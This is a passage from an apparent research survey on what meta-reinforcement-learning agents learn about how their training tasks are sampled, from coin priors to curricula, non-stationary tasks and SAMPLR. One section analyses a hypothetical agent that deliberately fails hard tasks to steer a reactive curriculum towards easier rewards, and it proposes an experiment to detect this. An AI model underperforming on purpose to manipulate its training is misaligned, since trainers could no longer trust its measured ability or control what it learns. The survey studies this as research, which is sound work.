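Graded on the five-grade scale, these results provide much stronger evidence of models of the current task than of the process that draws tasks.

| Study | Current task or hidden state | Process that draws tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alver and Precup | As-if behaviour | No clear test, since the two tasks were equally likely |
| Mikulik and colleagues | Information, and some evidence of use | As-if behaviour, under several samplers |
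| Kuo and colleagues, RL² | Information and use on the easier problems, with surplus content | As-if behaviour where its return was near-optimal |
| Kuo and colleagues, predictive agent | Information and use, in a compact form | As-if behaviour, and weak evidence of coping with a changed task |
| Shai and colleagues | Information | As-if behaviour, for the fixed rules of one source |
| Fang and Rajan | Use | Information about the layout that the grids share |

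Mikulik and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about the sampler, because they varied it. One of their coin tasks was the same as in the example from Ortega and colleagues, where the optimal predictor starts by giving heads a probability of 1/2. In another, the sampler favoured coins that mostly land tails, so the optimal predictor starts at 1/6. After a single head, the optimal probability rises to 2/3 in the first task and 2/7 in the second. The trained networks closely matched the optimal predictor for their own task, so their weights must reflect the sampler in some way.

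However, we can tell which sampler the network learned from only by its outputs, not by comparing memory states. The optimal predictor's counters for heads and tails start at 1 and 1 for the first sampler and at 1 and 5 for the second, then go up in the same way. The states therefore differ only by a constant, which the translator can add or subtract without losing accuracy.

Fang and Rajan's transformer comes closer to representing what the sampler produces. It represented corresponding locations in different grids similarly, even though the locations looked different, and its shortcuts relied on the layout that all the grids shared. This layout gives information about which tasks can occur, but not how often each one does. The experimenters also did not erase the shared layout from the transformer to see whether the shortcuts would disappear.

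To show that a network uses its sampler's odds, researchers could look for a change to the weights that moves the first prediction from 1/2 to 1/6. If the same change also moved the prediction after one head from 2/3 to 2/7, that would be evidence that it had altered a stored expectation about coins and not just the first prediction.

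## Do agents learn the rule that generates tasks or only its statistics?

The weights of Mikulik and colleagues' coin-predicting networks must reflect in some way the sampler that chose the coins' biases. There isn't much to know about that sampler beyond how often it produces each bias. With richer tasks there is more to learn, and an agent could learn it in quite different forms.

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, used a puzzle that makes the difference clear. The board is a 7 × 7 grid of covered tiles, and the agent has to uncover all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. One red tile is visible at the start. Each board is a task, and the sampler makes the red tiles form a chain, a tree or a loop by applying a simple growth rule repeatedly. An agent trained on many boards might memorise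 them. It might learn that red tiles tend to be next to other red tiles. Or it might learn that a chain grows in a straight line from both ends. We would expect these agents to perform differently:

| What the agent has learned | Boards from training | New boards made by the rule | New boards with similar statistics that break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of boards | Very good | Poor | Poor |
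| The statistics of the boards | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| The rule | Very good | Very good | Poor, unless it has something else to fall back on |

### From a list of tasks to a general method

The clearest evidence about memorised lists comes from models trained to predict. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks that were each defined by a hidden vector of eight numbers, w. The transformer receives examples of an input x and an output y, where y is w·x plus noise, and has to predict the next y. Before training, they drew M versions of w from a normal distribution, and they used only those M in training.

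They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. One knows the M training tasks and estimates w as a weighted average of them:

$$\hat{w}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\left(y_j-w_i\cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit the examples badly get almost no weight. This is the Bayesian predictor for the actual sampler. The other is ridge regression, a standard method that is optimal when w could be any draw from the normal distribution. It can therefore handle tasks that aren't on the list.

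With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the predictor based on the list of training tasks, and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The turning point, called the task-diversity threshold, was between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). More training data on the same tasks brought the transformer closer to the list-based predictor below this threshold and closer to ridge regression above it. The threshold was higher for larger models, and lower when training penalised large weights more strongly.

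Above the threshold, the transformer was less accurate on its training tasks than it would have been if it had used the list. It therefore differed from the ideal predictor described by Ortega and colleagues, which takes as its prior the distribution that the trainer samples from, here the list. Instead, it predicted as if its tasks came from the distribution that Raventós and colleagues had drawn the list from. It may have worked out how its trainer made the list, or it may simply have learned a good general method for regression, which might produce much the same behavior.

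Training on only part of the range of possible tasks can help separate these explanations. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) drew its training tasks from a cap on a sphere and tested transformers on tasks near the opposite pole. Transformers trained on a small cap failed there, but once the cap extended to about 120° from its centre, they did well over the whole sphere, including the part left out of training. At least in this case, the transformer had learned a method more general than the process that generated its tasks. An observer therefore couldn't tell from its performance near the opposite pole that training had left out that region.

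*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same shift from memorising to generalising in all its settings, which include linear regression and drawing balls from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) attributes the shift to two separate limits. The first is speed, because memorising takes longer with more tasks, while the general method takes about the same time to form regardless of their number. The second is probably capacity, because a network can store and retrieve only so many tasks. A capacity limit would fit with the higher thresholds that Raventós and colleagues found in larger models.

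What a network appears to have learned also depends on when training stops. When the smaller of Raventós and colleagues' two transformers was trained on 2¹⁰ tasks or fewer, it first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. Quadrupling the number of tasks nearly doubled the time before it turned back. Someone who tested such a network only early in training would find a general method and miss its later, greater reliance on the list of training tasks.

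A learner can improve on new tasks without losing accuracy on old ones. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compares two kinds of learner while holding the total amount of training data fixed, so more tasks means less data on each. With more tasks, the kernel learner, which relies on a fixed measure of similarity, became more accurate on unseen tasks but less accurate on training tasks. For the feature learner, which can change how it represents its inputs, the main effect was an improvement on unseen tasks.

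These experiments involve prediction but no choice of actions, and their thresholds don't transfer to other problems. For example, Humplik and colleagues' agents needed far fewer training tasks in their simpler environments.

### People follow the rule and agents follow the statistics

An agent can do well on new boards without having learned the rule that generated them, so Kumar and colleagues built a control set with similar statistics. They trained a network to fill in a missing tile from the other 48, using every board the rule could produce. They then started from random boards and repeatedly redrew each tile's colour at random, using the network's probabilities. The resulting boards look much like the originals, but most don't form a proper chain, tree or loop. The two sets did not differ significantly in the balance of red and blue tiles, or in how often neighbouring pairs and triples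 of tiles matched.

Kumar and colleagues trained separate recurrent RL² agents on the two sets, for a million boards each, and tested them on boards held out from training. They also recruited 50 people, half for each set, who played 24 boards without training.

People uncovered fewer blue tiles on the boards made by the rule than on the control boards, but the agents did better on the control boards. In one example, once people had worked out that the red tiles formed a chain, they uncovered only tiles along its line, while the agents still tried tiles elsewhere.

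People's success rate on boards made by the rule also rose in the second half of a board, as we would expect if they first identified the shape and then followed it, while the agents' rate fell. On the control boards, the agents improved as they went along and people did not. People did better on control boards that fit the rule by chance than on the other control boards, while the agents showed no significant difference.

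People did better than these agents on both sets of boards, so the agents might just have been poor learners. To check, Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a convolutional layer, which makes it easier to use the relations between nearby tiles. The new agent did better than people on the control boards but still did worse than them on the boards made by the rule.

This result has several limitations. The people had no training on the puzzle, so their preference for simple shapes came from elsewhere, and the experiment can't show what would give an agent the same preference. The network that made the control boards might also have produced patterns that other networks learn easily. Finally, the two sets of boards match only in their simpler statistics. Complete statistics would include the probability of every possible board, which would be zero for any board that breaks the rule. The experiment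 therefore separates the rule only from approximate statistics, and probably no control of this kind could do more.

Even so, knowing the rule would have helped the agents avoid blue tiles on many boards, and they did not learn it after training on a million boards. Rewarding an agent for knowing how the sampler works is apparently not enough to make it learn this as a rule. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents with other architectures or much richer training might learn such rules.

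### Training can also teach an agent not to adapt

The agents described so far at least respond to evidence about their task. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, asked when training should produce an agent that ignores such evidence. They used two slot-machine arms. One always gives 0. The other gives noisy rewards whose average, μ, changes from trial to trial, and the sampler draws it from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ. The agent has T pulls in a trial, which they call its lifetime. If it spends the first n on the uncertain arm and then chooses the arm that looks better, the best n is

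$$n^*=\arg\max_n\;\Big\{-n+\mathbb{E}\big[(T-n)\,\mu\;p(\hat\mu>0)\big]\Big\}$$

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ. The first term is the average cost of exploring, and the second is what the agent can expect from the remaining pulls.

Suppose for simplicity that one pull reveals μ exactly. If σₚ is 1, the uncertain arm is better in 16% of trials. Knowing μ then adds about 0.083 to the expected reward of each remaining pull, so trying the arm is worthwhile only if the trial is longer than about 13 pulls. If σₚ is 0.5, the arm is better in only 2.3% of trials, and the trial has to be at least 237 pulls long. Noisy rewards raise these thresholds because the agent needs more pulls to learn μ. In shorter trials, the best policy never pulls the uncertain arm.

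Recurrent agents trained on these problems followed the theory closely. Some explored and then chose, and others always took the arm that gives 0, even in trials where the other arm was better. An agent may ignore the uncertain arm because the sampler rarely makes it good, because the rewards are too noisy or because the trials were too short, and an observer can't tell which from this behavior alone.

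The same training can also produce agents with different strategies. Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks under conditions where exploring was only slightly better than not exploring. The networks differed only in their random starting points, but some never tried the uncertain arm while others explored and learned. When the gap between the two options was larger, all the networks adopted a similar strategy. When the gap is small, testing a single agent could therefore give a misleading idea of what agents learn from that task sampler.

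Trial length had a similar effect in a small maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the medium one could be in 5 places, and the largest could be in 11. Reaching any of them sent the agent back to the start. Agents trained on the shortest trials kept returning to the small reward. Those trained on longer trials searched for the medium reward, and those trained on even longer trials searched for the large one. When too little time remained in a trial to reach a distant reward, these agents switched to the small one.

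### Learning an algorithm from random worlds

A trainer who wants an agent to learn a general method can generate worlds at random, so that there is little to memorise. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, trained a very simple transformer on 5,000 random Markov decision processes, each with nine states and four actions. They wanted it to carry out SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on the experience in its input.

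SARSA estimates how much future reward will follow an action. Let φᵢ be the numbers that describe the state and action at step i, and let w be a list of weights, so that w·φᵢ is the current estimate. After n steps, the algorithm changes w to

$$w'=w+\frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big[r_{i+1}+\gamma\,w\cdot\phi_{i+1}-w\cdot\phi_i\big]\,\phi_i$$

The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is positive when things went better than estimated. The step size α controls how far w moves.

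A single attention layer can do this calculation. Its input has one column for each step, containing φᵢ, γφᵢ₊₁ and the reward, and a final column containing the number 1 and the current w. With the right weights, comparing the final column with each of the others gives the temporal-difference error for that step. The layer then multiplies each φᵢ by its error and by α, and adds the average to w. Liang and Lai prove that this reproduces the SARSA update exactly. They give a similar proof for actor-critic methods, which also adjust the policy directly.

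In their experiments, training produced weights with this structure. On 100 new random worlds, the transformer's results were almost the same as SARSA's. The same frozen weights also matched SARSA on a task where an agent has to walk around a cliff, which looks nothing like the random worlds.

Apart from an overall scaling, the weights that matter in this solution are zeros, ones, minus ones and α. They contain no information about which transitions the sampler tends to produce or the range of its rewards. The sampler still affects training, because the proof that training reaches the solution requires sufficiently varied worlds and starting weights already close to the solution. But replacing the sampler with an equally varied one would not change the solution.

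This is a somewhat extreme case, because Liang and Lai chose the algorithm themselves by training the transformer to imitate SARSA. Other proofs avoid imitation but cover only value estimation, not the choice of actions. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the softmax attention that transformers normally use and shows that each layer can carry out one step of a temporal-difference method. *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single layer can repeat such steps by writing out intermediate results. The error shrinks with each step until it reaches a limit set by the amount of experience. Both papers prove that the required weights are among the best possible for a training loss, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

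A general algorithm can still contain assumptions about its tasks. In *One for All*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) show that one set of transformer weights can estimate values in different domains, such as placing an object on a shelf and pressing a button with a robot arm. This requires the value functions to fit the same kernel, a rule for how much experience in one state should affect the estimate for another. When a model trained on one domain failed on others, they linked the failures to a mismatch in the kernel. So the weights can retain information about the training domain, but only as a broad assumption about which states are alike.

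### General methods reveal less about the sampler

Task diversity makes it harder to detect whether an agent has learned the sampler, for two reasons. First, a diverse sampler gives the agent less to know in advance. In the corridor, knowing the nine-in-ten odds saves the agent some walking, but if both sides are equally likely, even a perfectly accurate prior gives it almost no help in choosing a side.

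The other reason is that the agent may not learn everything it could about how its tasks are sampled. Raventós and colleagues' transformer was trained on tasks sampled from a list of 32,768. Using the list would have improved its training score, but it relied on a more general method. Someone who tried to work out the training tasks from the transformer's predictions would probably recover the broad distribution but not the list.

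The prior also becomes harder to detect as an agent gathers evidence about the current task. For the two samplers of Mikulik and colleagues, the best estimates of the probability of heads start at 1/2 and 1/6, but after 50 heads in 100 tosses they are 0.50 and 0.48. Tests of what an agent knows about its sampler should therefore focus on its earliest choices in a trial, before it has learned much about the task.

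An agent trained on a narrow sampler is easier to interpret, but it also fails more easily when the sampler changes. Memorised lists and fixed habits usually don't meet the middle standard for a partial model, because they don't respond correctly to signs of a change. A general algorithm may perform well after the change without any information about either sampler. Good performance on new tasks is therefore not evidence that an agent has a model of the sampler, unless the agent also adjusts its expectations about which tasks will come.

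### Recognising an unfamiliar task

Agents can fail outside the training distribution because of a trial's length as well as its content. Lange and Sprekeler found that their maze agents earned less reward per step the further the test length was from the training length, whether shorter or longer. They point out that this could be a problem wherever an agent doesn't know how long it has.

Ordinary meta-reinforcement learning gives an agent no incentive to detect unfamiliar tasks, because every training task comes from the same sampler. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes this in terms of risk and ambiguity. An agent faces risk when it knows the odds, as with dice, and ambiguity when it doesn't. A Bayes-optimal agent treats the two alike, because it always has a prior and acts as if the prior were correct.

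A cautious agent could instead consider several priors and value each action by the worst of them:

$$Q(a)=\min_{p\in\Delta}\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_o P(o\mid a,\theta)\,r(o)$$

where Δ is the set of priors, θ is the task, and r(o) is the reward for outcome o. Take the risky arm from the earlier example, which pays with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is bad. If the agent's priors give a good arm probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, then one pull is worth 0.32, 0.50 or 0.62. The cautious agent uses 0.32 and takes a safe arm that gives 0.4, which an agent with the single prior of 0.5 would reject. As evidence comes in, the priors move closer together and the caution disappears.

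Grau-Moya and colleagues argue that a single pessimistic prior would not have the same effect. They draw on Daniel Ellsberg's experiments, in which people choose between containers with known and unknown contents. Suppose someone avoids the unknown container because they expect it to hold mostly the losing colour. If the winning and losing colours swap, the same expectation should make that container attractive. Someone who avoids it both times must be responding to the missing information itself.

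To train agents to respond in this way, Grau-Moya and colleagues change the agent's training experience. They also give the agent the output of an ensemble, a group of other trained agents that tend to agree on familiar tasks and disagree on new ones. Training includes situations that are new to the ensemble, so the agent can learn what to do when the ensemble's members disagree. They report that agents trained like this become sensitive to ambiguity.

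Such an agent has information about training that the others lack. Its choices depend on disagreement in the ensemble, which indicates roughly which tasks the members' training covered. This disagreement reflects the limits of the sampler used to train the ensemble, but is a poor guide to how often that sampler draws each task. Most of the information is stored in the ensemble, so the agent itself may have learned only to be cautious when the members disagree.

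## What do agents learn when the trainer's choice of tasks changes over time?

In most of the experiments so far, the sampler draws each task independently and keeps the same odds throughout training. In others, each task may depend on the ones before it, or the trainer may choose tasks based on how well the agent is doing. In both cases, the agent could learn more about how its episodes are generated than the probability of each task.

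### Tasks that follow one another by a rule

Suppose the goal in the corridor switches ends after nine episodes in ten. Over many episodes it is at each end about equally often, so an agent that knows only these frequencies needs 10 steps on average. An agent that expects the goal to stay where it last was needs 14, because it usually walks to the wrong end first. An agent that knows how likely the goal is to switch heads for the other end first and needs 6, but it can do this only if its memory carries over from one task to the next.

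Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, call this setting a dynamic parameter Markov decision process. Each episode i has a hidden parameter z, which fixes the dynamics and rewards for that episode. Between episodes the parameter changes at random according to

$$z^{i+1}\sim p_z(z^{i+1}\mid z^i)$$

The new task depends on the previous one but not on the agent's actions. As in the corridor, the problem is hard because part of the state is hidden, but here the agent has to estimate that part, z, for an episode that hasn't started yet.

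### Predicting the next episode

Their method, Lifelong Latent Actor-Critic (LILAC), works as follows:

1. Before each episode, a recurrent network takes the estimate of z from the last episode, together with its own memory of earlier ones, and predicts the new z.
2. The policy plays the whole episode given the current state and this prediction.
3. Afterwards, an inference network reads the record of the episode and estimates what z actually was.
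4. The system adds the episode to a store and trains on batches of stored episodes, using the z that the inference network estimates for each.

A decoder gives z its meaning. It has to predict every next state and reward from the current state, the action and z, so z must hold whatever differs between episodes. The part of the training objective that deals with z is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}}=\mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_i\left(\sum_t\log p(s^i_{t+1},r^i_t\mid s^i_t,a^i_t;z^i)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z^i\mid\tau^i)\,\|\,p(z^i\mid z^{i-1})\big)\right)\right]$$

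where q is the inference network's estimate from the record τ of episode i, and p(zⁱ|zⁱ⁻¹) is the recurrent network's prediction. The second term penalises any gap between the two. It resembles the penalty in variBAD, which compares each belief with the one before it. That comparison suits a task that stays the same, whereas LILAC compares the new estimate with where its learned rule says the task should have moved.

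One test used a simulated robot arm that had to reach an invisible target. After every episode, the target moved 0.5 radians round a circle with a radius of 0.1. An agent that always reaches for the centre of the circle misses by 0.1, and one that reaches for the target's last position misses by about 0.05. Only an agent that predicts the movement can go straight to the target. In other tests, the wind and target speed changed for a running robot, and the payload changed for a walking robot.

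LILAC earned higher and steadier rewards than three comparison methods in every environment. Soft actor-critic, which learns from stored past episodes without any z, settled on an average behaviour, as did PPO, which learns only from fresh experience. The third, SLAC, infers hidden features of its environment but doesn't model how they change between episodes, so it had to work out each new task from the first steps of the episode, and did so poorly. Xie and colleagues ran each method only three times per environment, but these failures are what we would expect if LILAC's advantage came from predicting how the task changes between episodes.

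They also varied the target's speed from 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode, and LILAC did about equally well at every speed. It did better still when the target never moved, and they attributed the difference to errors in its predictions.

LILAC models one part of its training process, the rule by which one task leads to the next. The agent also uses this model, because its policy receives the model's prediction as an input and has no other information about a target it can't see. It is less clear whether the agent could predict correctly after the rule changed. Each speed was a separate environment, and an agent that has learned where the target goes from each point on the circle at one speed may know nothing about speed in general. LILAC also keeps updating its weights from task to task, so some of its adjustment to a new rule would come from further training.

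The designers gave LILAC a separate network and trained that network to predict z. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn the rule and benefit from it, but not that training on reward alone would produce such a model. The model also leaves out the rest of the training process, including why the target moves and that anyone is training the agent.

Later methods relax some of LILAC's assumptions. Its formal setting assumes that the next task depends only on the present one. A goal that spends two episodes at each end of the corridor breaks this assumption, because the goal's last position alone doesn't show whether it is about to move. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (2021) criticizes this assumption and instead fits a curve to the estimated task parameters over time. *DynaMITE-RL* (2024) criticizes LILAC's fixed intervals between parameter changes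 and allows the intervals to vary. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) forecasts the whole next environment from the last few episodes and lets the agent practise in that forecast.

Tasks can also change in the middle of an episode. In one experiment from *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), an unknown error in the agent's observations changes every 50 steps, and the agent learns its true size only after the episode. One model uses errors from past episodes to forecast the new ones, and another narrows down the possible errors using how the observations change after each action. The second model improved performance by itself, and the two together did better when past errors were available.

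### When old evidence goes stale

An agent that adapts by memory alone, with frozen weights, can do worse when tasks change than if it had remembered nothing. Suppose a corridor agent has trained on two-episode trials in which the goal never moved between episodes. If a tester now moves the goal between the episodes, the agent walks to the old end first and takes 15 steps, while an agent that had forgotten the first episode would average 10.

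*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, July 2026) is a survey centred on this problem. It calls remembered experience valid if using it leads to better decisions in the present environment than ignoring it would. Age is a poor guide to validity, because a single change can make recent experience misleading and an old task can come back. The survey recommends testing an agent with two memories that differ only in whether they include successful behaviour from before the change. The drop in reward when it is included measures how far stale evidence misleads the agent. A good test suite also brings an old task back, since an agent that quickly discards everything will pass the first test.

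They argue that an agent is unlikely to learn to doubt old evidence reliably unless its training includes cases where such evidence becomes wrong. So an agent's trust in its memory can reflect how its trainer arranged the trials. The corridor agent behaves as if it knew a fact about episode structure, that tasks last for a whole trial, but it may never have represented the possibility of a task changing mid-trial.

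Theory gives some idea of what frozen agents could achieve. The usual measure is dynamic regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that always follows the best policy for the current environment:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V_t^{\pi_t^*}(s_t)-V_t^{\pi}(s_t)\right]$$

*Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a transformer can match the best possible rate of regret growth on slot-machine problems whose rewards change by a limited amount. In a standard case, regret (the total reward lost by not always making the best choice) grows like T²ᐟ³ over T pulls. Ignoring constants, regret is 100 after 1,000 pulls and 10,000 after a million, so the average loss per pull falls from 0.1 to 0.01. LinUCB, a classical method designed for fixed rewards, can keep losing the same amount per pull however long it runs.

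Practice is less settled. Run and Ding list 12 open problems and rate how much existing work addresses each. Three have direct starting points, including benchmarks that track how an agent recovers after a change, and seven have only partial ones, such as choosing which memories to retrieve. They call the other two truly open: a theory of limited memories that contain misleading evidence, and protection against deliberately corrupted memories. They do not rank methods by performance, and they describe standards for reporting results as fragmented.

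### A curriculum that reacts to the agent

A curriculum changes with the agent's performance, whereas the target on the circle moves the same way however well the robot does. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes two methods that the Adaptive Agent's developers used to choose its tasks, because most tasks drawn at random were too easy or too hard to teach it much.

The simpler method compares the agent with a policy that does nothing. When the sampler draws a new task, both attempt it, and the task enters training only if their scores meet certain conditions. This can remove, for example, tasks that reward an agent for standing still.

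The other method, prioritised level replay, selects tasks with high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. Regret is zero for impossible tasks, because even the best agent would fail them, and for tasks the agent has mastered. The best possible score is unknown for most tasks, so the developers estimated regret from signs such as errors in the agent's predictions. The method keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimates. With probability p, the agent trains on a task from the archive. Otherwise, it attempts a new random task without training on it, and that task replaces the archived task with the lowest estimate if its own estimate is higher.

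For the Adaptive Agent, only the last episode of a trial counts towards the estimate. A task that the agent fails at first but solves by the end doesn't need more practice, while one it still fails after several attempts might. The developers report that both methods strongly improved performance and let the agent learn from less experience.

The agent's tasks depend on its weaknesses, which change as it trains. Because its memory starts blank in each trial, it can't notice that it did badly on one kind of task and is now getting more of that kind.

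### Learning the curriculum's odds

A curriculum can give an agent false expectations about the world it will work in. Suppose that, in the choice between a safe arm and a risky one from the section on Bayes' rule, the risky arm is good in 20% of real cases. A trainer might raise this to 50% during training so that the agent gets more practice with good arms. The best policy under the training odds is to try the risky arm first. At the real rate of 20%, that policy earns 0.82 over two pulls, while pulling the safe arm twice earns 1.00.

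Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. Their main example is a self-driving car. Ice is rare and hard to see, but a curriculum may favour icy roads because they are difficult, and the car may then learn to drive slowly in fair weather. In their analysis, the value of a policy after history τ is

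$$\overline{V}(\pi\mid\tau)\propto\sum_\theta\overline{P}(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta)\,V(\pi\mid\tau,\theta)$$

where θ stands for the settings of the environment, such as which stretches of road are icy, and P̄(θ) is how often they occur in the real world. Training on a curriculum replaces P̄(θ) with the curriculum's own odds and leaves the other terms alone. If the history already reveals θ, the replacement makes no difference, provided that the curriculum includes every real possibility. The harm comes when the agent has to act while still uncertain, and it can't be avoided by gathering evidence if the evidence is unavailable or too costly.

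The same reasoning should apply to the Adaptive Agent, whose tasks can have hidden rules. Before it has tried anything, its best guess about those rules depends on which tasks its curriculum includes most often. Unlike the car, it usually has several episodes to recover from a bad guess.

The obvious correction, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, is to let the curriculum control only the settings that don't cause this problem and draw the rest with real-world odds. They tested it on a task where the agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana, only one of which is correct. The apple is correct 70% of the time and gives a reward of 3, while the banana gives 10 when it is correct. Always choosing the banana therefore has the higher expected reward, 3.0 against 2.1. Always choosing the apple would be better only if the apple were correct more than about 77%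 of the time.

A regret-based curriculum that controlled both the rooms and the fruit did worst. It kept changing which fruit was the better choice, so the agent never had stable odds to learn. With no curriculum, agents struggled to get through the rooms, and their reward levelled off at about 1.0. The grounded curriculum controlled only the rooms and used the real odds for the fruit. Its agents learned to cross more rooms and to choose the banana.

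### Rare ice at realistic odds

Naive grounding has a cost when the rare cases need practice. If the curriculum can't add ice, a car that trains on realistic roads may never learn to handle it. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, which puts the agent in unusual situations but corrects what it learns from them. In the driving task, it works like this:

1. The curriculum picks a track, which may have far more ice than usual.
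2. The agent drives on it and builds up a history of observations.
3. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's exact position and motion, then redraws the ice using real-world odds, updated by the agent's history.
4. The agent's action is carried out in this second simulator, and training uses the reward and next state from there.

The curriculum determines how often the agent faces difficult situations, but the agent learns from outcomes that are as likely as they would be in the real world given the same history. If training reaches the equilibrium the theory assumes, the resulting policy is close to the best possible even in rare settings, whereas ordinary training on real-world probabilities guarantees this only on average.

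To test SAMPLR, researchers trained agents on short tracks with invisible patches of ice and then evaluated them on longer Formula 1 tracks. Ice covered about 6% of the track on average under the real-world odds. The table gives average scores over ten training runs.

| Ice in the test | No curriculum | Ordinary curriculum | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-world odds | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
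| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding on realistic tracks and did better on icy ones, significantly so at 40% ice and above. The ordinary curriculum scored lowest in every row, although on realistic tracks the difference between it and training without a curriculum was small compared with the variation between runs. It trailed the two grounded methods more clearly.

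Surprisingly, the ordinary curriculum showed the agents too little ice. Rewards are higher on ice-free tracks, and the regret estimates grow with rewards, so the curriculum probably rated those tracks as more useful. The direction of the bias therefore depends on how the trainer estimates regret as well as on which tasks are hard.

SAMPLR requires the trainer to know or estimate the real-world odds and to be able to reset the simulator to a chosen state. Jiang's thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), points out that other methods of this kind also need control over how the environment is set up. In the driving experiment, the second simulator was a perfect copy and the odds were exact, so the experiment tested the correction under ideal conditions.

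These experiments measured the rewards agents earned and the tracks they encountered, not whether the agents stored a prior internally. Even so, the results complicate the idea that an agent learns its task distribution. With an uncorrected curriculum, an agent may act on odds that match its training but not the real world. With SAMPLR, the agent learns to act on the real-world odds, even though the curriculum drew its tasks with different ones. The outcomes used in the weight updates shape the agent's expectations, and those outcomes need not follow the odds the trainer uses to draw tasks.

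### Could an agent steer its own curriculum?

When a curriculum reacts to an agent's performance, the agent influences which tasks it gets. It would be steering the curriculum if it chose actions because of that influence. Suppose the reward is 10 for succeeding at an easy task, 4 for succeeding at a hard one, and 0 for failing either. The trainer sets a hard task after each success and an easy one after each failure. An agent facing a hard task can succeed twice for a total reward of 8, or fail on purpose and get 10 from the easy task that follows. Over many trials, failing every hard task and succeeding at every easy one gives an average reward of 5 per trial, compared with about 4 for always succeeding.

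The agent would learn to fail deliberately only if training gave it credit for rewards in the next trial. Suppose a reward one trial later counts for a fraction γ of its value. Over the two trials, deliberate failure then earns 10γ and success earns 4 + 4γ, so failure is better when γ is above two thirds. In standard meta-reinforcement learning, credit stops at the end of the trial, so failing a hard task gives up a reward of 4 for no credited gain, and training pushes the agent towards success.

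The agent in this example doesn't need memory across trials, because it can see whether the present task is hard, and its weights can store a fixed habit of failing hard tasks and solving easy ones. It would need memory if the trainer's next choice depended on something it couldn't currently see, such as its last five results. It would also need the curriculum to respond quickly and by a stable rule, since otherwise its actions would have no consistent effect to learn from.

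The Adaptive Agent's training gives the agent little chance to steer its curriculum. One result changes the standing of one task in a very large pool, so it barely affects which tasks come next. Failure wouldn't necessarily bring easier tasks either, because a regret-based curriculum tends to repeat tasks that the agent could do better on. Selection between training runs may be an exception to the limit on credit assignment. A trainer who keeps the best of many agents, as in Carlsmith's StarCraft example, could favour one whose early failures happened to bring it a more useful curriculum.

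None of these experiments shows an agent steering its own curriculum. The nearest evidence is about an agent influencing another agent. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) describes an agent called LILI that predicts another agent's next strategy, much as LILAC predicts the next task, except that the strategy also depends on what happened in the last interaction. In air hockey, LILI received a bonus for blocking shots on the left, so it benefited if its opponent aimed there. It received a reward of 1.15 per interaction, compared with 1.0 for a version that modelled the opponent without trying to influence it. When all of the other agent's strategies were equally good for LILI, the two versions performed the same.

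*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) likewise trains an agent on its total reward across repeated interactions, with an extra reward for keeping its opponent's strategy stable. As the curriculum example requires, both methods carry information over between interactions, model how the other side will respond, and give the agent credit for what happens next.

Steering a curriculum may not be very different from steering a partner. Jiang and colleagues describe a curriculum as a game between a teacher that proposes environments and a student that learns to solve them. A direct experiment could give an agent credit across trials and train it with a curriculum that reacts to its results. A second agent would get the same sequence of tasks regardless of its own results. If only the first agent learned to fail hard tasks it could solve, that would be good evidence of steering.

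## Can an agent learn how another learner is trained?

LILI's opponent in air hockey chose each new strategy in response to the last interaction. If that opponent had been a reinforcement learner, a training process would have determined how its strategy changed, and LILI would have gained by modelling that process. An agent can also learn from records left by other learners. In both cases, it can observe how a learner behaves before and after its weights change, which it rarely observes in itself.

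### Imitating a learner from start to finish

The record of a reinforcement learner's training begins with clumsy episodes and ends with good ones. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate whole records of this kind. Their method, Algorithm Distillation, works as follows:

1. A standard algorithm trains a new agent on one task until it masters the task, and the system saves every observation, action and reward.
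2. The same happens on many other tasks. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 histories for their grid environments and 4,000 for a 3D maze.
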